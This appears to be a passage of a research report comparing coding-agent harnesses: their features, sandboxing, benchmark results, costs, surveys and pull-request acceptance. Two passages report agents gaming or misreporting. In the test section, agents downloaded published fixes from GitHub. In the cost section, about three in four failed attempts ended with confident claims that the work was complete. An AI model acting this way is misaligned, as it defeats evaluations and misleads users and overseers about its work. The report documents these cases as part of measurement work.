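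Nine systems also have hooks. A hook can block an edit, whereas an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it. The nine systems implement hooks in several ways. In Mistral Vibe a hook is a shell command, while in OpenCode it is a function inside a plugin, so a hook written for OpenCode would not run in Vibe. In Pi a hook is code that responds to one of about 33 kinds of event.

Eight systems support MCP, a shared protocol for connecting agents to outside services. The provider of a service, such as a database, supplies a small program called an MCP server. The harness gets a list of tools from the server, passes it to the model and forwards the model's requests. Without a shared protocol, connecting eight agents to twenty services would take 160 separate connectors instead of eight clients and twenty servers. Gemini CLI can also receive prompts and documents from a server,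 but most of the others can't. Pi's developers reject MCP and recommend ordinary command-line programs with a short text file explaining how to use them.

ACP, which six systems support, works in a similar way for editors. The editor starts the agent as a separate process and exchanges messages with it in a fixed format, so the editor's makers don't need a new integration for each agent. OpenHands can also use ACP to hand its work to Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, so that a rival's harness does the job inside an OpenHands conversation. ACP's designers did not have this use in mind. Claude Code and Codex are not among the six because each needs a separate adapter to use the protocol.

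### Where they differ

The agents differ most clearly in what they can do to the user's machine. Suppose the model issues a command to delete a folder outside the project. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks changes outside approved folders. OpenCode has no sandbox, but it parses the command, detects that the path is outside the project and asks the user for approval. Pi runs the command with the user's full permissions. Its developers argue that a partial sandbox would be easy to mistake for real protection. Claude Code has a sandbox that users can turn on.

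The two studies disagree about Gemini CLI. Rombaut lists it as having no isolation, while Barbaste and colleagues describe sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows, which they had already counted in April. Rombaut may have recorded what happens when the user has not turned a sandbox on, though this explanation appears in neither study. The disagreement is a reason not to treat any single count of features as exact.

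Harnesses also differ in how they handle long conversations, though how much depends on how finely one sorts the designs. Seven of the eleven harnesses in the July study use a model to summarise the conversation once it reaches a set length. Claude Code does this when about 13,000 tokens (short pieces of text) remain before the limit. Gemini CLI starts when the conversation fills half the context window, and keeps the latest 30% word for word. Pi and OpenCode update their previous summary, which helps preserve early decisions.

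Barbaste and colleagues conclude that these designs have converged, but Rombaut counts seven strategies across thirteen agents and concludes that they diverge. Both conclusions are reasonable, because the five agents that summarise automatically in Rombaut's table are all popular, and several of the more unusual methods come from research programs.

The harnesses also store their history in different ways, which affects how easily a user can recover from an agent's mistake. Aider replaces old messages in the conversation with the summary. OpenHands keeps every event and calculates a shorter view for the model. OpenCode stores messages in a database and takes a snapshot of the project's files at each step, so a user can undo both the conversation and the changes. Pi stores a session as a tree, so a user can return to an earlier point and try something else, but the files on disk stay as they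 are.

Some agents use several models, while mini-SWE-agent uses one for everything. Aider can use a cheaper model for summaries, and Gemini CLI chooses a model for each request. Codex uses a separate model to check whether an action is too risky to run.

Rombaut suggests that designs agree where outside constraints leave little choice, and diverge where nobody yet knows the best answer. Repairing software requires reading, searching, editing and running code, so agents that let the model choose its own actions all cover these four abilities, whether they have one tool or 37. Several agents also have the model specify an edit by quoting the exact text to replace, because models make more mistakes with line numbers. Most benchmark agents run commands in Docker containers, which are isolated from the host machine, because nobody is watching while they work. Interactive agents, which have a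 person present, vary widely in their approaches to isolation. No similar constraint determines the best way to shorten a conversation or store its history.

The explanation is plausible, but Rombaut arrived at it after seeing which designs agreed, and it is easy to find a constraint behind any agreement you already know about. A later change does fit the explanation, because an agreement that no outside constraint required ended within three months. In April, every system prompt in Barbaste and colleagues' sample that mentioned git, the standard tool for recording versions of code, told the agent not to commit changes unless the user asked. By July, Mistral had dropped the ban and was telling its agent how to commit, and OpenAI had removed the rule from Codex's newest prompts.

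Claude Code and Codex both use the name `PreToolUse` for a hook that runs before a tool, though nothing about programming requires that name. Imitation explains the match. Rombaut mentions imitation only briefly, as one possible reason for the similar edit formats.

### What changed between April and July

The three-month comparison is the closest either study comes to testing convergence directly. But the sample grew from eight systems to eleven between April and July, so the two totals are not comparable, and counting only the original eight gives a different result.

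| Feature | April, eight systems | July, same eight | July, all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| MCP | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Hooks | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Skills and MCP did not spread within the original group. Their totals rose because Hermes and OpenCode, which support both, joined the sample along with Pi, which supports only skills. Hooks did spread, if Barbaste and colleagues were right in April to consider them a distinctive feature of Claude Code.

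The same problem affects their list of features that spread during the quarter. Automatic snapshots of a project's files went from one system to three, but the two additions are Hermes and OpenCode, which weren't in the April sample. Their list also includes Codex's reviewing model, Guardian, as new since April, but Rombaut's April paper already describes it, along with Codex's tool search and its system for remembering past sessions. The clearest example of a feature spreading is planning mode, in which an agent can study a project but not change it. Two of the four model developers' harnesses had this mode in April, and all four did in July.

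There is evidence of copying beyond the hook names. Both Codex and OpenHands can read Claude Code's plugin format, and OpenCode looks for skills in Claude Code's folder. When a model misquotes the text it is trying to replace, OpenCode tries nine increasingly loose ways of finding a match, and comments in the code credit Gemini CLI and Cline, another open-source agent. Hermes has a similar nine-step method, and a code comment cites OpenCode as the inspiration.

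Codex can also import a user's saved sessions from Claude Code and offers to translate the settings. This makes switching easier, but it is weaker evidence of similarity than the copied names, because Codex would not need a converter if the two products stored sessions the same way.

Independent discovery is harder to prove. Codex and Claude Code both hide some tools until the model searches for them, but Codex ranks the results with a standard text-search formula, while Claude Code matches keywords. The different mechanisms suggest that the teams solved the same problem separately, although one could have borrowed the idea and written its own version. Valente documented a clearer case while developing Ark. The model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never opened, so Valente added a rule that it must read a file before editing it. Claude Code and Mistral Vibe have similar rules.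 Valente had studied Anthropic's account of Claude Code, but added the rule in response to the failure in Ark.

Barbaste and colleagues are not always consistent about whether an agent copied a design or arrived at it independently. OpenHands and Claude Code both put the unchanging part of the prompt first, so that the model's provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text. In one chapter they say OpenHands arrived at this design independently, and in another they list it among the features OpenHands adopted from Claude Code.

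Claude Code may also look more central to this copying than it is, because the researchers had only the March snapshot of its code. They could see its rivals become more like it, but not what Anthropic borrowed from them.

They also revised three of their April conclusions. In April they had argued that only harnesses tied to one provider could make full use of features such as prompt caching, and that the largest harnesses were the ones with sandboxes. Hermes, Pi and OpenCode contradicted the first claim, and Hermes and OpenCode contradicted the second. Both corrections came from adding systems to the sample, not from changes over the three months. The third revision reflects a change over time, because in April no harness in the sample used ACP to run a rival harness.

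In April, the researchers reported the wrong language for Codex's permission rules and overlooked a memory feature that OpenClaw already had. A feature that seems to have been added by July may therefore have already existed in April.

### Shared code and shared advice

Barbaste and colleagues list Qwen Code, Alibaba's copy of Gemini CLI, in their market survey but did not analyse its source code, so they can't say how far the two have diverged.

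Rombaut examined a similar case more closely. The developers of DARS-Agent copied the whole codebase of an earlier research program, SWE-agent, in order to add tree search to it. One file is a 700-line copy of SWE-agent's central class, and another contains a rewritten version of that class with the search added. The two programs still have much in common, but a bug fix in one does not reach the other.

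Anthropic's published advice may be another common cause, though Barbaste and colleagues leave its influence open. Claude Code's agreement with the advice isn't evidence of that influence, because Anthropic makes Claude Code. The other harnesses depart from the advice in at least two places, which suggests that it can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's engineers wrote that a prebuilt index could be a useful addition to searching on demand, but none of the eleven harnesses has an embedding index of code. The engineers also warned in 2025 that most coding tasks contain little work that agents can do in parallel, but seven of the eleven harnesses let a lead agent hand coding work to others, though mostly for exploring a codebase, where the warning applies less.

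### How far the findings reach

The two studies cover only two of the seven products compared in the previous section, Claude Code and Codex, and Rombaut excluded Claude Code because Anthropic does not publish its source. Cursor, Copilot, Devin, Antigravity and Kiro are closed source, so nobody outside the companies can check how they work, even if their manuals describe the same features. Gemini CLI's successor, Antigravity CLI, is also closed, so researchers may soon have less source code to read than they had in July.

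The samples probably understate how similar the agents are, because Rombaut removed agents that were nearly identical to others, and Barbaste and colleagues picked systems with different design philosophies. This makes the similarities they did find more impressive. But neither sample represents what most programmers use, and a count such as "nine of eleven" gives OpenClaw the same weight as Claude Code.

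Reading code also shows what a program can do, which may differ from what it does for a typical user. The text inside a harness can be misleading too. In OpenCode's editing tool, the text says an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but the tool contains no code to check this.

Agents can share parts and still be different products. Codex and Claude Code have become more alike in how they approve actions, since both apply written rules and then use a model to judge the risk. After that, Claude Code prompts the user, while Codex relies on the operating system to contain the command, a difference that a programmer would notice when leaving an agent running overnight.

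Some developers already treat harnesses as replaceable parts. In June 2026 the software company Databricks released Omnigent, an open-source program that runs other vendors' harnesses through one interface. It has 23 adapters, including some for Cursor, Copilot, Kiro and Antigravity, so it can run several products whose code outsiders can't read. In its main example, called Polly, Claude Code plans the work but writes no code. It hands tasks to harnesses from six vendors, each with a separate copy of the project, and its instructions require a different vendor's harness to review each result.

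Omnigent's code also shows why the parts are not fully interchangeable. Its developers keep a record of what each harness can do, but they have confirmed it with live tests for only four adapters. The shared interface includes a field that only Claude uses and a mode that works only with Codex. Omnigent also runs Claude Code inside Omnigent's own sandbox but lets Codex use the one it came with.

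## Tests of the same model in different products

If two coding agents were interchangeable, a model would solve about as many tasks in one as in the other. Most leaderboards can't show this, because their entries differ in both the model and the harness. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* ranks models on hard problems from open-source projects, but some ran in Claude Code and others in Codex, Devin or mini-SWE-agent.

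Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a grid of models and harnesses. They run every model in every harness on the same tasks and count how many tasks each pairing solves. They can then compare different harnesses running the same model, or different models in the same harness.

### A worked example

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested each of three small open-weight models in each of six open-source harnesses. All 18 pairings attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. The table shows the results for three of the harnesses, with averages added.

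| Tasks solved out of 100 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral Small | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 61 | 51 | 44 | 52.0 |
| OpenHands | 63 | 42 | 54 | 53.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 49 | 22 | 42.7 |
| Average | 60.3 | 47.3 | 40.0 | 49.2 |

The harness averages in the last column span about 10 points, and the model averages in the bottom row span about 20. If only these two effects mattered, adding them would predict every cell. mini-SWE-agent is 6.6 points below the overall average and Devstral is 9.2 below, so together they should solve about 33 tasks, but they solved 22. The shortfall of 11 comes from something about that particular pairing, which statisticians call an interaction, or from chance. The models account for 51% of the variation in the nine cells (measured by squared distances from the overall average), the harnesses for 16%, and interaction and chance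 for the remaining 33%.

Adding the other three harnesses reverses the ranking, with harness averages spanning 28 points and model averages 11. Two of the added harnesses, AutoCodeRover and Agentless, take the model through set stages, and Zhao and colleagues ran both without some of their usual testing steps. Whether the harness appears to matter more than the model therefore depends on which harnesses the researcher includes. The useful spread for judging whether products are interchangeable is the one among harnesses that a programmer might realistically choose between.

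Averages can also hide differences that a user would notice. OpenCode and OpenHands are one point apart on average, but GLM solved nine more tasks in OpenCode and Devstral solved ten more in OpenHands. Mistral developed Devstral with the company behind OpenHands, which may partly explain why Devstral did better there. Chance may also have played a part, because each model attempted each task only once in each product.

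### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. A gap between two harnesses' scores therefore means little unless it exceeds the gap between two runs of the same harness. Liu and Han (2026) compared these gaps in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then rerunning every model in at least one harness. They tested all seven on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of them on 445 of the remaining tasks.

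Switching to another harness changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as a typical rerun. Switching to another model changed 26%. No harness led consistently across the seven models. On the larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points in mini-SWE-agent's favour to 1.2 in Claude Code's.

Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in all three harnesses, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code scored about two points higher than the other two, a difference that could be due to chance.

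Other tests found similarly small gaps. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the vendors' own harnesses with LangChain's Deep Agents on 80 private tasks. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in Deep Agents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in Deep Agents. With Opus, Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on repository tasks and almost 24 ahead on programming-contest problems, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the average. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, and only 19 of them were contest problems, so this pattern needs a new test. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Gaps for the same model ranged from 0 to 8 points, and only the largest was clearly more than chance.

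Liu and Han did find some real differences. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on the larger set. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single model reply. When a reply reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points ahead on the larger set. A team that uses Qwen has a good reason to avoid OpenCode at its default settings, but this reason may not apply with other models.

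### Larger gaps

Several widely shared comparisons report much larger gaps. The investor Tunguz (2026) cites tests by the security company Endor Labs in which GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% in Codex and 87.2% in Cursor, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor. Quimby's *Harness Leaderboards Are the New Model Leaderboards* reports results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out on a command line. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 65.2% in the open-source agent Dirac, compared with 47.8% in Google's own run.

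Part of such a gap can come from how the testers connected the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite work by Zheng and colleagues (2026) in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A single run can also mislead. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a gap that would have passed a significance test on that run alone.

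Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) uses data from the agent leaderboard HAL to compare the same model in different harnesses. On 45 tasks that involve reproducing scientific results from code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 35.6 points higher in Claude Code than in a generic harness. That is a difference of 16 tasks, which chance can't easily explain. The older Claude Sonnet 4 gained 17.8 points. These results are good evidence that a harness can matter a great deal, but they don't compare Claude Code with a rival product such as Codex or Cursor.

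In *Using Braintrust to eval agentic setups from large-scale Hugging Face data*, Wang (2026) found that the harness explained about seven times as much of the variation in success as the model did. Wang analysed public records of agent runs, which don't form a planned grid of models and harnesses. As the worked example showed, a few unusual harnesses can produce a ratio like this even if the popular ones perform alike.

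### One tool and a hundred lines

mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the shell, kept pace with Claude Code when both ran Opus 5.5. Specialised tools may add convenience but no new ability. When Liu and Han removed the editing tools from Claude Code, Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the hard set, and the same was true when they removed the shell instead. They also report that *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* found capable models doing as well with only a shell, at lower cost.

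*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests agents on chains of requests that build on one another in the same project, whereas most benchmarks give the agent a single task in a fresh copy of a project. The researchers ran four models in Codex, OpenHands and Pi, and compared each pairing with the same model in mini-SWE-agent. None of the twelve pairings completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent did. GPT-5.6 completed equally many in OpenHands, while GLM-5.3-Flash did 29 points worse in Codex. In seven of the twelve comparisons, the difference could have been due to chance. GLM-5.3-Flash also broke things that had worked before more often, with a regression rate of 26% in mini-SWE-agent and between 36% and 62% in the fuller harnesses. The researchers used mini-SWE-agent as their main harness throughout the study, so the set-up may have suited it best.

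A minimal harness works less well with some weaker models. Devstral solved 22 of 100 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, and in half of its failures it got stuck or used up its budget. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on the hard tasks, 11 of 45 attempts in mini-SWE-agent ended because the conversation no longer fitted in the context window. Claude Code and OpenCode, which shorten the conversation, lost at most one attempt each this way, although they also failed most of the same tasks. Liu and Han cite a more direct test by Lewis (2026), in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when the window held only 20,000 tokens.

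Lin and colleagues, whose work Barbaste and colleagues summarise, tried to improve a harness automatically. They started with an agent much like mini-SWE-agent and had software use records of earlier runs to revise its tools, memory, subagent settings and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools). The revised agent solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified, and its harness also worked with models from other families. When the researchers tested the components separately, the tools, middleware and long-term memory accounted for the improvement, but the system prompt alone did not.

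Harness work can therefore raise scores, at least from a bare starting point, and a better model can raise them further. In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent running Opus 5.5 without any of those additions solved 93.1% of 391 tasks from the same benchmark.

### Thirty-five releases with one model

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* tests whether a harness improves as its developers work on it. The researchers ran 35 successive releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, always with the same model. Scores did not rise significantly, and some early releases did better than later ones. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

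Releases with many new features tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.44) but also cost more to run. Scores fell most often after changes to the model connection or to context handling, while changes to security and extensions were mostly harmless. The changes behind every decline that the researchers documented had passed the project's automated checks, which test whether the code works but not how well the agent performs.

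Fifty tasks are too few to detect small changes between two releases. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. A steady rise over 35 releases of Qwen Code would be easier to see, but that is only one product. Liu and Han ran a similar check with a year-old release of Claude Code, and Opus 5 again stayed within one task of its usual score on the hard set.

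These results weaken the argument that similar scores show the products are converging. If a year of development barely changed Claude Code's score with a given model, the products may have performed about equally well a year ago too. Much of that year's work went into features such as cloud runs, parallel agents and approval settings, which a benchmark of single bug fixes hardly tests.

### Cost per task

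The products often differ more in cost than in success. The table shows the average cost of one attempt at a hard task in Liu and Han's tests, calculated from token use and list prices. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash figures cover two runs, and the others cover only the first.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ¥1.81 | ¥0.97 | ¥0.56 | 3.2 |
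| HY4-Preview | ¥2.86 | ¥4.13 | ¥2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | ¥0.31 | ¥0.35 | ¥0.41 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

Each harness is the most expensive for at least one model. Claude Code begins every request with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But total token use also depends on how many requests the model makes and how much of the conversation the harness resends. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite its short instructions, because it needed 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

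Token counts can exaggerate differences in price. Vats and Golev found that one harness used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another with the same model. Most of the tokens in a long run are repeated text, for which providers charge less. DeepSeek charges about 3% of its full rate for repeated text, while the maker of GLM-5.3-Flash charges about 29%.

KIberblick's *Welcher Coding-Agent passt zu welchem Modell?* (2026) reports on a larger test by the startup Runta, which ran 22 harnesses with five open models on 62 terminal tasks, attempting each task four times. The choice of model explained 92.8% of the variation in cost. With the same model, the most expensive harness cost 1.8 to 5 times as much as the cheapest but did not reliably solve more tasks. Codex was the cheapest of the 22 with GLM-5.3 but only the sixteenth cheapest with Kimi K3. Runta sells the environment it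 ran the tests in and has not explained how it chose the tasks.

Almost two-thirds of the money in Runta's tests was spent on failed attempts. With the best-value harness for each model, about three in four failed attempts ended with a confident message that the work was complete. When that happens, the user pays for the tokens and also has to discover the mistake.

KIberblick advises teams to try agents on ten to twenty of their own typical tasks and measure the cost of each solved task. A trial that small could show a fivefold difference in cost, but not which of two good harnesses succeeds more often, since even 45 tasks are too few to show that.

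### Models trained for one harness

A grid treats the model and harness separately, but a developer may have trained a model to use its own harness. OpenAI's guidance on evaluations allows for this. It recommends using a shared harness, or a set of harnesses chosen in advance, for a controlled comparison. If the aim is to find out what a system can do, it recommends the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably choose.

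Models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, in a study by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) that Liu and Han cite. The effect seems much smaller for most commercial models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the three outside harnesses. KIberblick also describes an independent analysis of about 930,000 public benchmark runs, in which only some OpenAI models and Claude Haiku 4.5 did measurably better in their maker's harness.

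Vendors still advertise an advantage from running their models in their own harnesses. Zhipu AI claims that its ZCode harness scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code when both run a GLM model, which Zhipu makes. That difference is smaller than the 5 or so points that Liu and Han could reliably detect with 445 tasks. In Runta's tests, GLM-5.3 gave the best value in Codex, OpenAI's harness.

### Similar products or weak tests

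Similar scores could mean that the harnesses are equally good, or that the tests are too easy to separate them. The tests are too easy for the best models. Opus 5.5 solved at least 93% of the larger SWE-bench set in all three harnesses, so a perfect harness could have added no more than seven points. Terminal-Bench's developers acknowledge that leaderboard scores had bunched together on their older tasks, and they have released harder ones. No pairing of agent and model solved more than 30% of *Harbor-Index*, Terminal-Bench's newer collection of hard tasks.

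Difficulty can't explain all of the similarity, though. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved only 10 to 15 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, which left plenty of room for a better harness to help. Most of the other models solved about half, and no harness led consistently. For self-contained repairs with a capable model, the popular harnesses Liu and Han tested probably succeed about equally often.

The tests are also narrow, which is a stronger objection to calling the products interchangeable. Liu and Han ran each attempt in its own container, so a command that damaged the rest of the machine would not have lowered the score unless it also spoiled the fix. The score therefore doesn't reflect the fact that Codex has a sandbox and Pi doesn't. No person was present to approve an action, correct a misunderstanding or read the finished code. Liu and Han also had to cut off internet access, because in 71% of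 early attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent had downloaded the published fix from GitHub.

Some benchmarks now report more than how often agents succeed. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* lists cost, running time, safety refusals and how often agents cheat, alongside a combined score. Two products with the same combined score could differ on any of these measures.

The controlled tests above also cover few commercial products. They include Claude Code and Codex, but not Cursor, Devin, Antigravity or Kiro. In November 2026, according to KIberblick, GitHub began publishing a comparison of Copilot, Claude Code and Codex running the same model, but GitHub is testing its own product against rivals.

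Existing scores can't show whether performance has converged, because the benchmarks change too quickly for scores from different dates to be comparable. The July edition of Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* compared Claude Code, Cursor's terminal agent and OpenCode, all running Claude Opus 4.7. By November the company had chosen GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna for its harness comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions of the index between May and November 2026, and by the eighth the company had replaced or regraded all three original benchmarks.

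## What developer surveys and public repositories show

Benchmarks don't cover the people who choose and pay for coding agents. If developers thought the products were interchangeable, they would switch for a small saving or a larger usage allowance, and would have little reason to favour one over another at the same price. Surveys show which products developers say they use, and public repositories record some of the work they do with them.

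### Which products developers use

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains makes IDEs and sells its own coding agent, Junie, so it has an interest in the results, but its survey is the most carefully sampled of the large ones. The company set a quota for each region and reweighted the answers by several factors, including how well respondents knew JetBrains products.

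| Product | Use at work, January 2026 | Use at work, May–July 2026 | Awareness, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% in mid-2025 | 21% | 79% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% | 65% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% | 75% |
| OpenCode | – | 7% | 42% |
| Antigravity | about 6% | 6% | 47% |

Use of Claude Code more than doubled in about half a year and use of Codex grew fivefold, which would be surprising if changing products were hard. But not all of that growth came from switching, since Claude Code and Codex together gained 34 percentage points, while Cursor lost 6 and Copilot lost 8 over a full year. In January, JetBrains (2026) found that 90% of developers already regularly used some kind of AI tool at work, so many of the new users probably came from chatbots or added a second agent to the one they had.

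Developers use some of the products they know more than others. Three in four had heard of Cursor, but only 12% used it at work. Claude Code was the most used AI coding tool for 31% of all developers, or about four in five of those who used it at all. Developers who saw no difference between the products would be unlikely to favor one this much unless it was cheaper or their employer chose it. But they may prefer Anthropic's models rather than the harness, since Claude Code subscribers get no other models.

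The ranking also depends on the country. In the United States, 47% of developers used Claude Code at work. In India, 15% used Antigravity, more than twice the worldwide share. In China, the share using Cursor fell from 28% to 16% in about half a year.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found a much smaller gap between the leading agents, with Claude Code at 66% and Copilot at 59% (*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). These percentages are probably higher than JetBrains' because they cover people who use agents, not all developers. That doesn't explain why Copilot nearly ties with Claude Code in Stack Overflow's survey but has about half Claude Code's share in JetBrains'.

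Differences in who answered may explain it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but only about 14,400 people answered its question on attitudes to AI. Our World in Data, which republishes some of the results, warns that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. It also notes that the survey asked about AI tools in the "development process" until 2025, and about "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work" in 2026, so a rise between those years may partly reflect the new wording.

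The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, ran a smaller survey in early 2026 with just over 900 responses. When asked for their favourite tool, 46% chose Claude Code, 19% Cursor and 9% Copilot. The newsletter invited its readers to take part and promised them a detailed report in return, so the results describe engineers interested enough in AI tools to spend ten to fifteen minutes on a questionnaire about them.

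That survey also suggests that many people don't choose their own agent, so usage shares partly reflect companies' purchasing decisions. *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) reports that 75% of respondents at the smallest companies used Claude Code, but Copilot was ahead at large ones. Engineers at large companies may like Copilot better, or their employers may find it easier to buy from Microsoft, which many already pay for other software. In an April pulse survey, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 50% of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers, and argued that executives' support was shaping what companies buy.

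### Using two products at once

Stack Overflow's figures for Claude Code and Copilot add up to 125%. If both are percentages of the same group of respondents, at least a quarter of that group used both tools. In The Pragmatic Engineer's survey, most respondents used two to four tools.

JetBrains' figures suggest less overlap. The six shares in the table, plus about 9% for JetBrains' own AI products, add up to 110%, or 1.1 products per developer. Smaller products would raise that number a little. The Pragmatic Engineer's count is probably higher because its readers are keener on new tools and because "tools" includes chatbots. Orosz (2026) recalls in *Deepdive* that Copilot and ChatGPT were mentioned more often than everything else combined in the newsletter's 2024 survey.

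If a developer reports in a survey that she uses two coding agents, her answer doesn't show whether they are substitutes or do different jobs. Suppose she pays $20 a month for Claude Code and $20 for a ChatGPT plan that includes Codex. She might use either one for any task and switch when she reaches its usage limit. The products would then be substitutes, with the second subscription serving as spare capacity. Or she might have Claude Code write changes and Codex review them. The products would then do different jobs, and losing either would leave a gap.

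Prices give people a reason to subscribe to two interchangeable products. A developer who uses up Anthropic's $20 plan can move to the $100 plan, or add a rival's $20 plan and pay $40 in total. The second part of the newsletter's survey report, *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026* (Gergely Orosz, 2026), describes growing concern about costs and more engineers running into usage limits. Both are plausible reasons to add or change products, but they don't prove that people did so.

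Two products are substitutes for a task if a developer who reaches the usage limit on one partway through takes the task to the other, but not if she waits for her allowance to renew. Usage logs could show which she does, but a list of the products she uses cannot.

Developers probably substitute one agent for another in some of their work. Stack Overflow's respondents mostly used AI to generate code in areas they knew (67%) and to debug (61%), while only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Every product in the JetBrains table can generate code and debug. A developer with two agents has probably used both for the same kind of work at some point, even if she has a favourite for each kind.

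### Counting pull requests

AIDev is a dataset of GitHub pull requests by five agents: Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it in July 2025 with 456,535 pull requests. *AIDev* (2026) describes a later version with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories.

Codex opened 90% of the pull requests in the first version, and Claude Code opened only 0.3%. Amplifying's more recent *State of the Coding Agent Market* reports about 1.6 million public pull requests with Claude Code's mark in one week of October 2026, compared with 318,000 for Codex, 119,000 for Cursor's agents, 12,000 for Copilot's agent and 11,000 for Devin.

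Some of that reversal is real growth, but the rest comes from how researchers identify an agent's work. Devin and Copilot's agent open pull requests from their own accounts, so anyone can count them exactly. A programmer who uses Claude Code in a terminal opens the pull request under her own name, and the only clue may be a line that credits Claude as co-author. For Codex, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, searched for branches whose names begin with "codex/". These methods find different fractions of each product's work and miss changes made without a pull request. The totals are therefore a poor guide to market share, and Copilot's 12,000 leaves out most of what people do with Copilot in an editor.

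### Which agents' work gets merged

Researchers often compare agents by the share of their pull requests that projects accept, because a maintainer who merges a pull request has at least judged it good enough to keep.

Three studies do this in different ways. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses 7,156 closed pull requests from AIDev, each with at least one review or comment from someone other than its creator. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) averages each agent's acceptance rates across types of task. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected 9,428 closed agent pull requests from 489 popular Python repositories, up to November 2025. The percentages for their study are merged pull requests divided by the total.

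| Agent | Reviewed pull requests | Average across task types | Python repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.9% | 83% | 90.0% |
| Cursor | 74.5% | 67% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 71.9% | 66% | 75.8% |
| Copilot | 68.0% | 45% | 69.4% |
| Devin | 61.6% | – | 37.8% |

Codex leads every column, but the other rankings and the gaps between agents vary. The gap between first and last is 16 points among the reviewed pull requests and 52 in the Python repositories. Cursor is second in one study and fourth in another. Some samples are also small. Claude Code's 71.9% comes from 139 pull requests, and Devin's 37.8% from only 50 repositories, so a few strict projects could have lowered it.

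One possible reason for such gaps is that agents are given different mixes of tasks. Two equally good agents might each have 90% of their documentation changes and 60% of their new features accepted. If documentation made up 80% of the first agent's work and 20% of the second's, with new features making up the rest, their overall acceptance rates would be 84% and 66%, a gap due entirely to what people asked them to do. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that projects generally merged changes for narrow, well-defined tasks more often than changes that required a broad understanding of the code.

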